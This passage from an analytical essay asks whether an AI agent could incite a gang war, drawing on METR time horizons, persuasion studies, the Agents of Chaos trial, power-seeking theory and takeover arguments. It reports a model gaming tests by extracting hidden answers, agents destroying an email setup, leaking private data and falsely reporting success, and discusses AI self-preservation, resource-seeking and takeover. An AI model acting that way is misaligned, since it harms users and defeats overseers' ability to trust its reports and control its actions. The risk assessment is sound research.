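If the agent gets enough money to be certain of finding someone willing to act, its overall chance of success doubles to about 6%. That is still small because the other four conditions are as uncertain as before. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each of the five conditions would need about an 87% chance of being met.

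These numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem, so the 3% is not an estimate. Nobody has measured any of the five probabilities, and they would vary widely from place to place, with the first close to zero in most towns.

The calculation also leaves out two things that could make success more likely. One is that the conditions are probably not independent. Somebody with local knowledge would also be better at recognising a rivalry and sounding credible. In the extreme case where all five are met together or not at all, the overall chance would be 50% rather than 3%. This is presumably why a gang leader, whose position meets most of the conditions, can start a war much more easily than a stranger can.

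An agent could also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an agent would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 23 attempts. A person might give up long before that, but a program need not. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because each failure could leave behind suspicious people, closed accounts and evidence for the police, and an agent that misunderstood gangs in one city would probably misunderstand them in the next. Still, low odds on a single attempt are less reassuring when trying again takes little effort.

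### Knowing whether the agent caused it

If an agent sent its messages and a shooting followed, it would be hard to show that the agent had caused it, because shootings between gangs happen anyway. Chicago had more than five gang-related murders a week in 1994, so a message sent to almost any gang there that year would have been followed within a few days by a murder somewhere in the city, even if nobody had read it.

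Looking only at the gangs the agent contacted does not solve this. Suppose two gangs have a 30% chance of a shooting in any given month, and the agent's messages raise it to 40% (these numbers are also invented). If there is a shooting that month, the chance that it would not have happened without the messages is only about one in four, assuming the messages never prevented one. A more volatile rivalry is easier to set off, but it is also harder to prove that anyone set it off. Location does not help much either, since Papachristos notes in a later project that violence in American cities returns to the same streets decade after decade.

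Researchers with far better data face the same difficulty. Papachristos had detailed police files on every murder and could tell that one killing followed another between the same two gangs, but not that the first caused the second. Some of his "replies" may have been unrelated to the earlier killing, so the 45% figure could overstate how often one killing causes the next.

The evidence on social media is weaker still. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) found that aggressive posts increased in the two days after posts about loss. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* puts the increase at 13% on the first day and 21% on the second, and adds that no research had established how aggressive posts relate to violence offline. A death could easily lead to grief, angry posts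 and a later shooting without the posts contributing to the shooting.

Because of this uncertainty, the owner of a program like ChaosGPT could falsely claim that the agent had caused a real shooting, and the claim would be difficult to disprove. An agent that had pushed a feud into violence might also go unnoticed, because everyone involved would have their own reasons for acting and might sincerely deny that a few messages had influenced them.

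A paid attack is easier to trace. An order and a payment can leave records, and a suspect can tell police who gave the instructions. Investigators might well use that evidence to establish that an agent had commissioned a shooting. To blame the agent for a war, they would also have to show that the gangs would otherwise have stayed at peace.

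## Which of these steps can current agents carry out?

AI agents now do a great deal of work, mostly at computers. Running AutoGPT for a day could cost $20 in 2023. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In an earlier edition, published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

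Starting a gang war would be a long project that depends on other people. Researchers have tested agents fairly thoroughly on long projects, but they have much less evidence about how well agents deal with people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

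1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

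The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. When an agent completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By the same logic, an agent that sent a thousand unconnected messages to gang members would not be carrying out a long task, even if it took weeks.

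*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the estimates up to February 2026. For the last row of the table, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's coverage of METR's November update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
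| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

### Why the latest figures are rough

A set of tasks can distinguish between two models only if at least one of them fails some of the tasks. The set METR used for most of 2026 had about 230 tasks. METR called it "nearly saturated" in February (METR, 2026) and noted in March that none of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Lee points out that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns on its page that any measurement above 16 hours on that set is unreliable.

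Cheating makes the figures rougher still. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
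|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The trend is clear enough, but it would be a mistake to put much weight on the difference between a four-day horizon and a six-day one.

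A 50% success rate is also low for a plan that gets only one chance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's time horizon was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. Part of that gap may come from the curve METR fits to its results, since METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% figures for recent models and cut the 50% figures by up to a third.

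Success rates are lower in real workplaces. At OpenAI, agents working without help succeeded at an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

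Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to calculate time horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He puts METR-style estimates 33 and 41 times higher. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR's human testers are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. But even a full tenfold correction would leave the METR-style estimates three or four times higher. Naam's explanation, that real work is messier than a test, seems right.

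### Errors that add up, and errors that get repaired

Errors add up over a long task even when an agent is much more reliable than in the earlier AutoGPT example. If it gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any damage. Only the other mistakes are fatal, so the chance becomes:

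(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^100

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes can handle ten times as many steps as one that corrects none, even though it is no more accurate on each step. This probably explains much of the growth in time horizons. A harness can also help by keeping records, retrying failed steps and checking results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) describes how these measures can counter an early false belief about the state of a task, which can otherwise lead to bad decisions later.

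An agent can repair a mistake only if it can see the mistake and undo it. Suppose ten of the 100 steps require winning someone over, each attempt works 80% of the time, and a failed attempt puts the person off for good. Even if the agent does the other 90 steps perfectly, its chance of getting through those ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and better coding skills would barely improve it.

The calculation also treats every mistake as bad luck, when only some are. On METR tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks the agent always failed, which is another reason to doubt that a few dozen attempts at starting a gang war would be enough.

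Luck played a larger part in other experiments. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variation in results occurred between runs of exactly the same set-up. They used open models from the Qwen3.5 family, which are weaker than the best agents, so the figure may not apply to stronger ones. Still, it shows that a single success or failure is poor evidence of what an agent can reliably do.

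### Which of AutoGPT's problems remain?

Current agents doing well-defined computer work have largely overcome the loops, weak memory and distraction that limited AutoGPT. An agent that kept repeating the same failed search could not finish a job that takes a programmer a week.

Outside that kind of work, agents still have milder versions of the old problems. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to email, chat, files and scheduled jobs. When the researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered. They eventually fixed this by restricting it to unread mail. In another test, a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. The agent started two background programs that would have run forever, then reported that the set-up was complete.

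Memory has improved mostly through the harness. OpenClaw gives an agent a file of long-term notes, a daily log and a search tool, and prompts it to save anything important before older text drops out of the model's input. But a model can still misread a written record. One agent mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began publicly posting its source code to compare with the other copy. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

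When agents stray from a task now, they seem less distracted than overeager to take initiative. Researchers told two agents to answer each other's messages, and within an hour the agents had designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. They then stopped on their own.

Wiedmann and colleagues tested an idea similar to AutoGPT's written self-criticism. They found that asking an agent to verify its answer barely changed how it checked its work, even when they instructed it not to submit anything it had not convincingly verified. Giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour a lot. But a checking tool needs something to check against, and no such tool exists for a rumour.

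A more complex harness does not always improve an agent's performance. Salman and colleagues compared OpenClaw with NanoBot, a much lighter harness, on 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a smaller set of tasks that they measured in more detail, OpenClaw typically took about three times as long as NanoBot.

### Work that a program can check, and work that it can't

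Agents have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check whether they succeeded. One reason is that reinforcement learning has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. Coding problems come with tests, and maths problems may have known answers. Success at starting a gang war, however, is poorly defined and takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, explains that either problem makes reinforcement learning harder to use.

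METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are very different from dealing with gangs, but the results suggest that a model that can complete a week of programming will not necessarily do well at work that calls for judgement.

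METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly finds that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. An agent trying to start a gang war would need all three.

In OpenAI's records, agents are not generally worse at tasks involving language and people than at software. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. But reporting results to colleagues who want to read them only requires a clear message, so success at it doesn't show that an agent could change what a hostile stranger does next week.

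Agents are also weak at planning. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Some of that may be habit, since researchers like choosing their own projects. Still, it means the long successes often included a person who noticed when the agent was going wrong.

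Office work that spreads over weeks better shows how agents perform when the facts are scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model on it in mid-2026, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. (A newer version has come out since, and meeting every requirement is a strict standard.) The stronger models' errors were also harder to spot, because these models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A plan built on local feuds would depend on such details, and nobody would tell the agent which ones it had missed.

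Even that test uses a fixed set of documents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the same criticism of METR's older tasks, quoting METR's own list of how they differ from real work. None of them involved dealing with other autonomous agents, and very few punished a mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the time horizon. That conclusion is too strong, since OpenAI's success rates on real work also rose steeply over the same year. But his objection holds for gang wars, where every important step involves other people and a mistake can end the project.

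### What persuasion experiments have found

There is solid evidence that a language model can change someone's mind in a short conversation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

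In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a short message written by the model. A month later, somewhat over a third of the effect remained. The set-up the researchers had tuned hardest for persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

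These are large effects for a few minutes of text, and newer models may well do better. However, the experiments were kinder to the persuader than a gang would be:

- The participants had agreed to take part and to read what the model wrote. A gang member can block an unknown account after one message.
- They talked to the model alone. A young man who hears a rumour about a rival can ask his friends, who may know more than the sender.
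- They moved a slider on a survey. Nobody had to risk prison or injury to act on the new opinion.

The difference between opinion and action matters most. Neither experiment measured how often a slightly stronger opinion leads someone to violence. So even if a message made ten gang members a little angrier at a rival, we couldn't use a shift on an opinion scale to estimate the chance of a shooting.

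However, an agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, and an approach that affects one person in a thousand could still matter if that person is armed and impulsive. This is a serious worry for single acts of violence, but less so for gang wars, because a gang's members decide together how to respond and can compare the messages they received.

### Two weeks among researchers

Persuasion experiments test one conversation at a time, so *Agents of Chaos* is more informative about sustained contact with people. In February 2026 Natalie Shapira and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, two running on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each had its own rented machine, lasting memory, a command line without the usual restrictions, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also handled their own email. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them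 and tried to make them misbehave.

The study reports eleven cases. In the first, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked for confirmation and went ahead, which wiped the email set-up on its own machine. It then reported success, although the email was still on the mail provider's website. The owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

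Other failures came from misjudging people. A researcher with no authority over one agent blamed it for a lost message, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, and later the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but when asked for the whole email containing it, the agent forwarded the number along with bank and medical details.

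In the remaining cases, agents used up their owner's computing resources, accepted a false identity, picked up unsafe habits from one another, or passed defamatory claims among themselves. The last case is the closest in the study to spreading a rumour, but the claims went to other agents, which may be far more trusting than a suspicious teenager.

The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, they refused to help forge an email's sender and turned down one attempt at manipulation. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and reported the striking ones, so the study can show that these failures happen but not how often.

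The agents' lack of initiative may be the most relevant result for a gang war. OpenClaw woke them every half hour to continue their work, but they rarely pursued a plan when woken. They usually asked a person for detailed instructions instead, even when that person had told them to act on their own. Early in the study, scheduled jobs often failed to run, which may explain some of this, but the agents still showed little initiative after an upgrade fixed the problem. They also needed a lot of human help to set up the email accounts, although one agent managed it alone after hours of research and repeated fixes.

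The agents' social mistakes would be damaging in a feud. An agent that hands over private emails because a stranger sounds rushed could as easily reveal its plans to a gang member who questioned it. An agent that reports success when it has failed would be a poor judge of whether two gangs believed its story. Better models have come out since February, and a harness with tighter permissions would have prevented several of the failures, but no comparable study has yet shown that the newest agents handle people much better.

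### Where a gang war falls

This evidence covers some parts of the task much better than others:

| Part of the task | Can current agents do it? |
|---|---|
| Collect public information and keep notes for weeks | Yes, with a good harness |
| Write fluent messages to many people | Yes |
| Shift the opinion of someone willing to talk | Often, by a limited amount |
| Recognise a rivalry that is about to turn violent | Untested, and probably poorly |
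| Gain the trust of people who are wary of strangers | Untested over weeks |
| Predict how a gang will react | Untested, and probably poorly |
| Get people to commit violence and keep it going | Untested |
| Stay ahead of police and mediators | Probably not for long |
| Tell whether the plan is working | No |

The parts that agents can do are mostly the parts that were never the obstacle. Better writing would not make a stranger credible.

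Agents may be able to carry out some of the steps marked "untested". Nobody can ethically run the direct experiment, so the evidence on the most important rows may stay thin while agents get much better. Researchers could run a harmless version, such as asking an agent to spend two months persuading two feuding allotment societies to share a tool shed, with the members' consent to the study and no help from staff. The agent would have to learn who resents whom, earn some trust, and recover when a well-meant message causes offence. Repeated failure would be fairly good evidence that the agent couldn't start a gang war, but success would not show that it could, because people need much less persuading to share a shed than to commit violence.

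Longer time horizons will not necessarily close the gap. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year, agents would complete checkable tasks about ten times as long as they do now. An agent with a ten-week horizon could keep a plan and its records in order for a summer. But it would still have to find out whether anyone believed it, and the people who knew would have good reasons not to tell it.

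## How do resources change what an agent can do?

Because an agent can gain resources as it works, a test of what it can do today may understate what it could do next month. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), offer a vocabulary for this. They use "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system has for influencing the world, and distinguish three kinds of capability:

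- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any resources at all. A chatbot saved on a disk that nobody has loaded is still capable of conversation in this sense.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the resources it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after getting more resources from where it stands. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

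Suppose two copies of the same agent each have to get 500 leaflets printed for a school jumble sale. Both can browse the web and send email, but only one has money, a balance of £200. Their absolute capabilities are identical because they run on the same model. The agent with money can order the leaflets immediately. The other can't, but it could ask the school for a card number or persuade a local printer to donate the leaflets, so the job is within its reachable capabilities. If someone cut off its browser and email, it could no longer do the job, even though the model would be unchanged.

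Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. On this view, opening a bank account for an agent would call for a safety audit.

One weakness of the definition is that reachable capabilities cover whatever a system could "eventually" make available, which could be almost anything. A probability is more useful. Say the penniless agent has a 40% chance of getting the money, would then succeed 90% of the time, and would succeed only 5% of the time without it. Its overall chance is:

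0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%

A tester would measure a 5% success rate if the agent had no money and no chance to get any, and 90% if the tester gave it £200. The chance of success falls quickly if the agent needs several resources it doesn't have. If it needs three and has an independent 40% chance of getting each, it would get all three about 6% of the time.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

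In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers specifically counteracted this. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Its goals don't include money or survival, but more computing power would help it win, and it can't win while switched off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

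The argument is about what would be useful to an agent, and that depends on the effort involved. An agent looking for a cheap train ticket has little use for a million pounds, and earning it would take much longer than finding the ticket. Gathering resources makes more sense when a goal is difficult or has no natural end, such as making a shop as profitable as possible.

Starting a gang war is difficult, so an agent with that goal might begin by earning money. An agent raising funds for an animal charity might do the same. Someone monitoring the agents could therefore notice unexpected resource-gathering early on without being able to tell what it was for.

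### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds with a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They measure an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how much reward it could earn from there, averaged across many possible sets of rewards.

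Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a corridor from which it can choose room B, C or D. If each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, each room is equally likely to be the best of the four, so the right door is the better choice 75% of the time. The best reward available averages 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right one.

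The result does not depend on the rewards being random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the right door is optimal in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for worlds with a suitable symmetry, in which one choice leads to copies of everything the other offers and possibly more. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that choice as favour the other. If room A stands for being switched off, and the other rooms for things the agent could do while running, staying on is optimal in most arrangements.

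The theorem does not show that trained models seek power. Trained models are not optimal. The theorem also counts arrangements of rewards, whereas developers choose rewards for particular purposes rather than at random. Even if most possible goals favour keeping options open, training might rarely produce one of those goals. And a model that earned high rewards in training need not be trying to get reward afterwards, since it may just have picked up habits that worked.

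Turner and Prasad Tadepalli weakened the first of these assumptions in 2022 by showing that a similar tendency holds for many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them toward different outcomes. This covers many more systems, but someone would still have to show that the parameter settings that training tends to produce are spread across outcomes in the way the theorem needs.

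### Measuring an agent's options

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to measure an agent's control over its surroundings without reference to any goal. They define empowerment as how much an observer can learn about the later state of the world from the agent's action. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, each half the time. If one always opens the garden door and the other always opens the cellar, an observer who knows which button the agent pressed also knows where it can go, and so gains one bit of information. If neither button does anything, or if a door opens at random whichever button the agent presses, the observer learns nothing from the action, and empowerment is zero.

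For an action a, a current state s and a later state s*, the measure is:

empowerment = average of log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

The fraction compares how likely the later state is when we know the action with how likely it is when we don't.

In a small game, researchers can work out an agent's empowerment by counting how often each action leads to each state. This fails with web pages and conversations, where almost every text is unique and two different sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues instead recorded agents at work and converted the texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. They then trained a program to match earlier moments with later ones, with and without information about the agent's action. The difference between the two scores gives an estimate of empowerment.

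The estimates tracked the true values closely in simple games, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On simulated websites, agents with higher empowerment performed better in three of four areas. The exception was online shopping, possibly because the agents found reasoning about prices harder than navigating the site.

One of their experiments shows the effect of a single resource. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value comes from the approximation, since true empowerment cannot be below zero. Logging in let the model do much more, though the model itself had not changed.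 Its tasks required it to log in, so the result is not evidence that it sought power for its own sake.

Aimless activity can also raise an agent's empowerment score without giving it more control. On one simulated website, agents running on the open model Qwen left the site for the real internet in 40% of runs, which raised their scores even though they failed their tasks.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence over what others believe, decide and do. This is its most serious limitation for assessing whether an agent could start a gang war. An agent that convinced a gang leader of a false rumour might score lower than one that logged into a shop.

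### Trying again

More resources also let an agent make more attempts. At the invented 3% chance per attempt from the section on gang wars, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

To allow for the damage a failure can do, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure puts an end to the whole project. The chance of success within n attempts is then:

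p × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

With p still at 3%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the project | Success within 20 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 100% |
| 5% | 31% | 38% |
| 10% | 22% | 24% |
| 20% | 13% | 13% |

If each failure has even a 10% chance of ending the project, unlimited attempts are hardly better than 20. Doubling each attempt's chance of success from 3% to 6% would help much more, raising the chance of success within 20 attempts from 22% to 38%.

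The risk of discovery would probably also rise as failures accumulated and people began to connect them. If the risk is 2% after the first failure and rises by two points with each further failure, the chance of success within 20 attempts is 22%, and the first ten attempts account for 20 points of it.

The odds are also lower if all the attempts share a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's approach is sound, in which case each attempt works 30% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is hopeless. A single attempt still has a 3% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is only about 10%. A capable agent might change its approach after a few failed attempts, but it would need to find out why they failed.

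An agent that ran many copies of itself at once might be able to make several attempts before anyone reacted to the first. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a burst of similar incidents may be easier to notice than a single one.

### What money can and cannot replace

Money works best as a substitute for capability when the buyer can check what the seller delivers. An agent can pay for a translation and ask someone else to check it. It can also rent computing power by the hour to think for longer or run more copies of itself. The median OpenAI researcher was spending $2,400 a day on agents by October 2026. At that rate, $10,000 would last about four days, so an agent with a modest balance couldn't run a large workforce for long.

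Local knowledge is harder to buy because the agent may not be able to tell whether it is accurate. The agent could pay somebody to explain a feud, but that person might be wrong, out of date or loyal to one side, and checking the answer would require much of the knowledge the agent was trying to buy.

Money also doesn't reliably buy loyalty, since a person who helps for £50 may change sides for £100, or when the police arrive. Trust is even harder to buy, because an offer of money from a stranger can make people more suspicious. Running more copies of the agent doesn't solve this. A hundred copies could read a hundred local newspapers in an afternoon, but they would still lack the trust that comes from growing up with people in the neighbourhood.

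An agent could get around some of these problems by paying a person who already had the trust and knowledge. The outcome would then depend largely on that person, who might take the money and do nothing, or have plans of their own.

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists abilities that an AI system might need to take over the world. One is earning income, which could pay for computing power or for influence over people. Another is getting people to help, knowingly or not, through trade, persuasion, deception or coercion. Baum treats these as separate abilities, which seems right, since an agent could be good at making money but bad at getting anyone to follow it. Baum judged that the models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might need, though today's models are much more capable.

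### Could enough copies overpower people?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that numbers could make up for a great deal. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) asks only whether AI systems could win if they aimed at it, and leaves open whether they would. It argues roughly as follows:

1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
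2. Each copy could do the work of a capable person at a computer, so together they could earn money, do research and acquire more computers.
3. They could use that wealth to recruit human allies and obtain equipment and places that people could not easily shut down.
4. If they worked together, they could overpower humanity without any of them being cleverer than a person.

The number in the first step is based on early estimates of how much computing power a human-level model would need, so it could be far off. The argument would still hold, since even a few million copies would make up a very large organisation.

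RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* supports part of this reasoning, arguing that speed, memory, low cost and ease of copying make ordinary machine intelligence powerful. It also claims that a superintelligence already exists, spread across millions of models and agents. This uses the term too loosely, because agents that work for different owners on unrelated tasks have no common goal, whereas Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies working together.

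Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe a future in which AI is much more advanced but people and organisations still hold most of the control. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system. For example, an agent that rewrote its own code to reason better would not gain signing rights on a company's bank account.

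Similarly, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Donald Trump is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Scientific brilliance would not give him the same power, which Patel says is why physicists don't run the world. He expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than one AI outthinking everyone.

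Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to Karnofsky is that the copies would start out with none of the things that make a large group of people powerful. Someone else would own their computers, and they would have no legal standing. They could turn work into wealth, and wealth into control, only if banks, landlords and governments would deal with them, so even a hundred million clever copies could still depend heavily on people.

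Karnofsky's side can reply that people maintain these limits, and those people can be bribed or fooled, or can find it profitable to relax them. In one scenario Baum describes, companies voluntarily hand over more and more of the economy to AI because automation is profitable, until they can no longer manage without it. A reader of Patel's essay added that one AI is already a kind of collective, since it can copy itself and share memories. Copies may therefore cooperate much more easily than people do, although the reader doesn't explain how they would win the trust of outsiders.

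Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to be slow partly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. But they concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The danger from deliberate misuse then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

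In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position further with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of its effects on society to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That makes it harder to rely on developers to keep dangerous agents away from money and accounts, because anyone with a suitable model could give an agent both. They propose a range of defences in which making models safe is only one part and society's resilience is central.

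Despite this disagreement, both sides support some of the same policies. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* jointly with forecasters who expect much faster change. The paper supports independent audits and keeping AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own.

For a gang war, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that trust and authority are scarcer than intelligence. But an agent would need far less power than Karnofsky's scenario involves, perhaps only influence over a few dozen people for a few weeks, in a place where a feud was already close to violence. If a bank refused to open an account for the agent, its owner could lend it one, and the police might not hear about the agent until after the first shooting.

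## Can agents get money and human help on their own?

AI agents have run shops, tried to sell printed mugs, traded cryptocurrency and hired decorators, often with real money. Almost none has covered its costs by selling to strangers. Agents have done better when people gave them money out of curiosity, and they have found it fairly easy to hire people as long as somebody else paid the wages.

The result of Amjad Masad's money test therefore depends on why customers pay. An agent has earned its money if the customer would have paid an ordinary seller about as much for the same thing. If people pay because they like the idea of an AI shopkeeper, they are paying for novelty. The two can be hard to separate, since someone might buy a mug for both reasons. The difference matters for harmful goals because an agent that has to hide that it is an AI can't sell that novelty.

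### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment was called Project Vend, and the shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic explained that Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler, and that Claudius's email tool could not send real email.

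Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

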